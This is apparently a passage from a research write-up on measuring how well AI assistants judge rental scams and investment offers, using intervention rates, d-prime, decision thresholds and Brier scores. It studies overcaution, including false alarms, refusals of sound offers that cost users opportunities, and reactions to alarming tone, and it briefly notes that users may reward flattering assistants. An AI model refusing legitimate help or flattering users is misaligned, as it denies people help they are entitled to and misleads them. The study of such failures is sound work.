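At each stage of a conversation, a model chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and identified any suspected problem. The researchers counted verifying, warning and stopping as stepping in. The d′ values below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Stepped in, unsafe conversations | Stepped in, legitimate conversations | d′ | Stepped in with the right diagnosis |
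|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 3.9 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 1.0 | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | −0.2 | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

GPT-4o caught slightly more of the unsafe conversations than GPT-4.1 mini but was much worse at telling them apart from safe ones, because it raised twelve times as many false alarms. Llama was more likely to step in when nothing was wrong. It also reacted to tone, stepping in during 17.5 percent of unsafe conversations with neutral wording and 32.5 percent with alarming wording, although the facts were the same.

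The researchers scored timing separately, since a warning that arrives after the renter has paid is of little use. Claude and both GPT models always stepped in before the dangerous request if they stepped in at all. Llama was late in 8 of 58 cases.

They also scored whether Claude identified the right problem. In 60 conversations, the contact was real but had no control over the property. Claude stepped in during 51 of them but identified that problem in only 16. A wrong diagnosis can lead to useless advice. For example, a renter who confirms that the contact works for the agency may pay with more confidence than before.

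A smaller test on job offers gives reason not to rely on a single d′. Claude still intervened in 77 of 80 unsafe conversations, but it also intervened in 17 of 20 legitimate ones, which lowers its d′ from 3.9 to 0.7. When it read each complete conversation once, it intervened in 62 of the unsafe ones and only 1 of the legitimate ones, for a d′ of 2.4. Reading in stages gives a model several chances to raise a false alarm. An excellent score on rental scams is therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge newsletters or behave over a long chat.

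The scoring treats "verify" and "stop" as equally serious false alarms, which a test of investment advice shouldn't do. A renter who verifies a legitimate landlord loses a few minutes, but one who walks away may lose the home.

### What a wrong warning costs

Suppose that a fraud would cost the user $10,000, and that checking the seller costs $200 in time and delay. If the check always exposes a fraud, advising it pays whenever

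p × 10,000 > 200

where p is the chance of fraud. The threshold is 2 percent.

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, gives the general rule that acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is above L / (L + P), where L is the loss from acting needlessly and P is the gain from acting when the problem is real. Here L is $200 and P is $9,800, the avoided loss minus the cost of the check, which again gives 2 percent. The paper stresses that the ratio of L to P varies from person to person. For a user with only $1,000 at stake and the same $200 check, the threshold is 20 percent, so the right advice can differ for two users facing the same chance of fraud.

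A warning can therefore be worth following even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one offer in 200 is a fraud. When the selective assistant warns, the chance of fraud is about 4 percent, so the user should pay $200 for the check. When the cautious assistant warns, the chance is only 0.8 percent, which is too low to justify the cost.

Refusing to help needs a higher threshold than checking, because a needless refusal harms the user more than a needless check. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses a similar choice in medicine by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without further tests above the higher one.

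Suppose that an assistant's check catches 90 percent of frauds, that refusing to help always prevents the loss, and that refusing help with a sound offer costs the user $2,000 in lost opportunity. Checking then beats doing nothing when the chance of fraud is above 2.2 percent, and refusing beats checking only when it is above 60 percent. These assumptions favor refusal, because a refused user can get the payment steps elsewhere. The more users who do so, the higher the second threshold should be. The WhatsApp group is probably above that threshold, and the newsletter is far below it.

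Researchers can build these costs into a score called net benefit, which *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses to compare medical tests. For a threshold t, it is

(bad offers caught) − (false alarms) × t / (1 − t)

with both counts expressed as shares of all offers. If 10 percent of offers are bad and t is 2 percent, the cautious assistant scores 0.087 and the selective one 0.088, which is practically a tie. If 30 percent are bad, the cautious assistant wins, by 0.285 to 0.269. So the worse judge can be more useful when frauds are common and checks are cheap, although the better judge would win again if it lowered its cutoff to match.

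If the threshold is 60 percent and 10 percent of offers are bad, both assistants have negative scores. Neither is accurate enough to refuse help based on its warning alone.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Thresholds are useful only if the assistant's probabilities are about right. Researchers can check this by grouping offers according to the probability the assistant gave that each was bad. Of the offers it rated 30 percent likely to be bad, about 30 percent should turn out bad.

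The Brier score combines this with discrimination. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the offer was bad and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. Take 100 offers, of which 10 are bad:

- An assistant that says 60 percent every time scores 0.34.
- One that says 10 percent every time scores 0.09. Its probabilities match the facts perfectly, but it never helps anyone choose.
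- One that says 80 percent about ten offers, eight of them bad, and 2 percent about the rest scores about 0.04.

The Brier score doesn't measure the consequences of errors. If an assistant says 1 percent when the true chance is 5 percent, the error adds only 0.0016 to its expected score, but the estimate falls below the 2 percent threshold, so the user skips a check worth making. Saying 70 percent when the true chance is 90 percent adds 0.04, 25 times as much, but doesn't change the assistant's advice. Researchers should therefore report net benefit alongside the Brier score.

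Few replies contain a probability, and users may read "looks very much like a fraud" in different ways. One could show the reply to people who haven't seen the offer and ask them how likely fraud seems. Burke and colleagues had participants express their beliefs by placing 20 balls in five bins, from losing most of the money to making a lot. Placing balls is easier than naming percentages, but each ball represents 5 percent, which is too coarse for a 2 percent threshold.

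### Matched pairs of offers

To test how an assistant handles performance claims, one could give it pairs of offers that differ in only one fact. If its replies to the two offers differ more than its replies to the same offer given twice, that fact must be the reason.

| Fact that changes | First version | Second version | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the record | Sharpe ratio of 1 over one year | The same ratio over four years | Chance of skill rises from 15% to 45% |
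| Number tried | The seller's only newsletter won five years in a row | It is the best of the seller's hundred | Chance of skill falls from 32% to 12% |
| Registration | The firm and its contact details match the official register | The person offering to manage the money isn't on it | Advise against paying until the user has checked |
| Wording | A cheap index fund with a plain advertisement | The same fund with a fee discount that "ends Friday" | No change in the verdict |

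The percentages assume that one manager or newsletter in ten is skilled and use the same odds as the earlier examples. The test should give the assistant those assumptions, or score only whether its doubt moves in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

The last pair detects assistants that react to tone. The test should also include the reverse case, a fraud written in calm, professional language with no deadline. In some cases the user should ask whether the offer is legitimate, and in others the user should ask only for a multiplication or payment instructions, as the app and WhatsApp users did.

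Next, users should push back, as in Powdthavee's experiment. Half should insist without evidence and half should present real evidence, because a test that rewarded only firmness would favor a stubborn assistant. Real evidence should change the assistant's verdict much more than insistence does.

The test needs many offers. With 100 bad and 100 sound offers for each assistant, the gap between a d′ of 1.8 and one of 2.6 is just under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With 400 of each, the same gap is almost four standard errors. Twenty rewordings of one advertisement don't count as twenty independent offers. *Beyond Detection* therefore treats each rental setting, with all its versions, as one unit when it estimates uncertainty.

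### What if the product was just lucky?

To measure whether an assistant's skepticism is well calibrated, researchers have to know which offers were bad. Later returns are a poor guide, because a worthless fund may do well for years. An assistant would still have been right to doubt that fund's three-week record.

An evaluation avoids much of the difficulty if it separately scores the assistant's answers to two questions: is the offer fraudulent, and how much evidence of skill does the track record provide? For a lawful fund that got lucky, the right answers are "no" and "very little", whatever the fund's later returns.

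For the second question, researchers can simulate sellers. If a computer generates a hundred worthless strategies and advertises the best, the researchers know how many it tried and that none has merit. They can then calculate the right probability and compare the assistant's answer with it. Because the records are invented, the assistant also can't rely on remembering how a real fund turned out. Real sellers differ in ways a simulation leaves out, so the test should also include some real advertisements.

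Burke and colleagues took some of their fraudulent pitches from Federal Trade Commission enforcement actions. Such cases are a good source, but an agency's complaint is only an allegation, and frauds that regulators have caught may be easier to recognize than others. Researchers should prefer cases that a court has decided, and remove the names so that the assistant can't recall news coverage of them.

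The test should include some offers that can't be resolved from the information given. One of the four conditions in *Beyond Detection* covers claims that nobody has disproved but that the renter can't yet safely rely on. Many real investment offers are like this when the user first sees them. The assistant should respond by advising a check, and it should lose points for saying either "this is a fraud" or "this is fine".

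Researchers can still check the whole method against real newsletters if they judge them in groups. By Metrick's figure, luck moves a typical ten-year record by about 3 percentage points a year. Suppose an assistant rates 200 newsletters today, and researchers compare the returns of the better-rated half with those of the rest over the next ten years. If the newsletters' luck is independent, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.4 points a year. In practice many newsletters would hold similar stocks, so the error would be larger. The result would also arrive long after the model had been retired, so this would test the approach more than any particular assistant.

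### What users do afterward

An assistant could score well on all of this and still leave its users no better at judging offers. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news items and discussed them with GPT-4o over a month. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percent while they had its help, but when they judged new items alone in the fourth week, they did 15.3 percent worse than at the start. The assisted judgments alone would not have revealed this decline. Its size is uncertain because the study was small and each unaided test had only a few new items.

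A randomized trial could test this for investment offers. Participants would be assigned to get no help, the standard warning about past performance, an assistant told to be cautious about everything, or an assistant that follows the six steps. They would judge a mix of sound and bad offers, first with their assigned help and then alone, one month and six months later. The later offers would have to be new, and different participants should see the sets in different orders, as in the experiment by Seabrooke and colleagues. Burke and colleagues kept 90 percent of their participants, so keeping people for six months is feasible.

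An invitation to join the study shouldn't mention fraud. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) told participants in a phone-scam experiment that a call might be fraudulent, and they were highly suspicious from the start. People who expect a trick will look for one without any help. Inviting them to "compare investments" would be closer to ordinary life, and the researchers could give a full explanation afterward.

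Participants should also make choices with real money. Researchers could give each of them $50 to divide among simulated investments with known odds and let them keep what they end up with. *Too Good To Be True*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a trial in the Philippines in which 5,000 people will each judge ten investment advertisements, some legitimate and some fraudulent, and then receive one of three kinds of advice. About a month later, the researchers will test them in a real-world setting and debrief them immediately. Results are due in 2027. The trial doesn't test AI assistants, but a later one could use the same design.

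The hardest outcome to measure is whether users felt respected. Researchers can ask users whether the assistant answered the question, explained its doubts and left the decision to them. But users may give the highest ratings to an assistant that flatters them. The fairest comparison is among users whose first opinion was wrong, including those who distrusted a sound fund, because an honest assistant has to disagree with all of them. Researchers should ask again after revealing which offers were sound, since users who nearly invested in a fraud may feel differently about a warning that first seemed condescending. They could also record whether users choose to consult the assistant about their next offer.
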